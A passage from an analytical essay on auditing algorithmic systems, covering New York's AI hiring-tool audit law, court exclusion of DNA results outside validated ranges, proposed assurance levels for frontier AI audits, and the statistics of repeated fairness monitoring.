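### Deterrence and evidence for courts

Audits can change behaviour even when they measure bias badly. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some New York employers had stopped using AI hiring tools, although nobody was enforcing the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to have an effect by making employers measure their results and ask whether they need the tools.

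This is a real effect, but it may not reduce discrimination. An employer that drops a tool goes back to human recruiters, who may be more biased, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them. Wright and colleagues therefore suggest that employers also publish figures for whatever they would use instead of the tool. Without those figures, an applicant who sees a ratio of 0.75 can't tell whether a human would treat her group better or worse.

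The case for audits as evidence is stronger. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded DNA results because the samples fell outside the range established by the laboratory's own validation study. The audit protected individual defendants by setting a limit that a judge could apply to a single sample. This limit isn't a full case guarantee, since the software can still be wrong about a sample within the range, but it is more useful to a defendant than an average error rate. Defendants therefore lose substantial protection when a laboratory sets no such limit.

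Hiring audits could provide evidence too, if employers had less to gain by hiding them. Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum ratio and defining the law's scope by what a tool does, so that employers can't opt out by describing their decisions differently. They also note that no "safe harbour" protects employers from liability for what they publish. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send every audit to a public repository and keep old versions available. They found follow-up audits from 2024 for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and employers or auditors sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The repository and the wider scope seem the most urgent of these changes, because a minimum ratio has little effect on employers that can decide the law doesn't apply to them.

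### Assurance levels and continuous monitoring

Readers of an audit need to know how thoroughly the auditors checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of companies that develop the most capable models. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's claims and examine the whole organisation, including its security and how it makes safety decisions. At the highest level, they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

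The paper puts best current practice at level 1 and recommends level 2 as the next goal for leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. The paper also calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties, for payment arrangements that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw their accreditation. Some contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and might gain from such a regime, but the two cases above support most of these proposals.

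A similar scale would be useful for simpler systems. A hiring audit could get the lowest grade if it used random scores, a higher grade if it used pooled data, and a still higher grade if it used the employer's own applicants and actual cut-off. Readers could then distinguish between three audits with the same ratio of 0.9. The grade would describe the strength of the evidence, so an audit of a biased tool could still get a high grade.

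Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state the conditions under which it is valid, such as the model version, and to expire when they no longer hold. A major change would trigger a new review, and automatic checks would cover whatever changes quickly. Vadlamani and colleagues treat this as a statistical problem, in which the auditor repeatedly estimates the risk that a system in use has broken a stated limit.

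Repeated checks need more careful statistics than a single audit. If a monitor tests a fair hiring tool every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). The monitor therefore needs stronger evidence at each check before raising an alarm, which makes it slower to detect a real problem.

Monitoring is also limited to what the organisation can observe. A lender can compare approval rates between groups every month, because it knows its own decisions. To monitor false refusals, it would have to know which refused applicants would have repaid, which it cannot observe.
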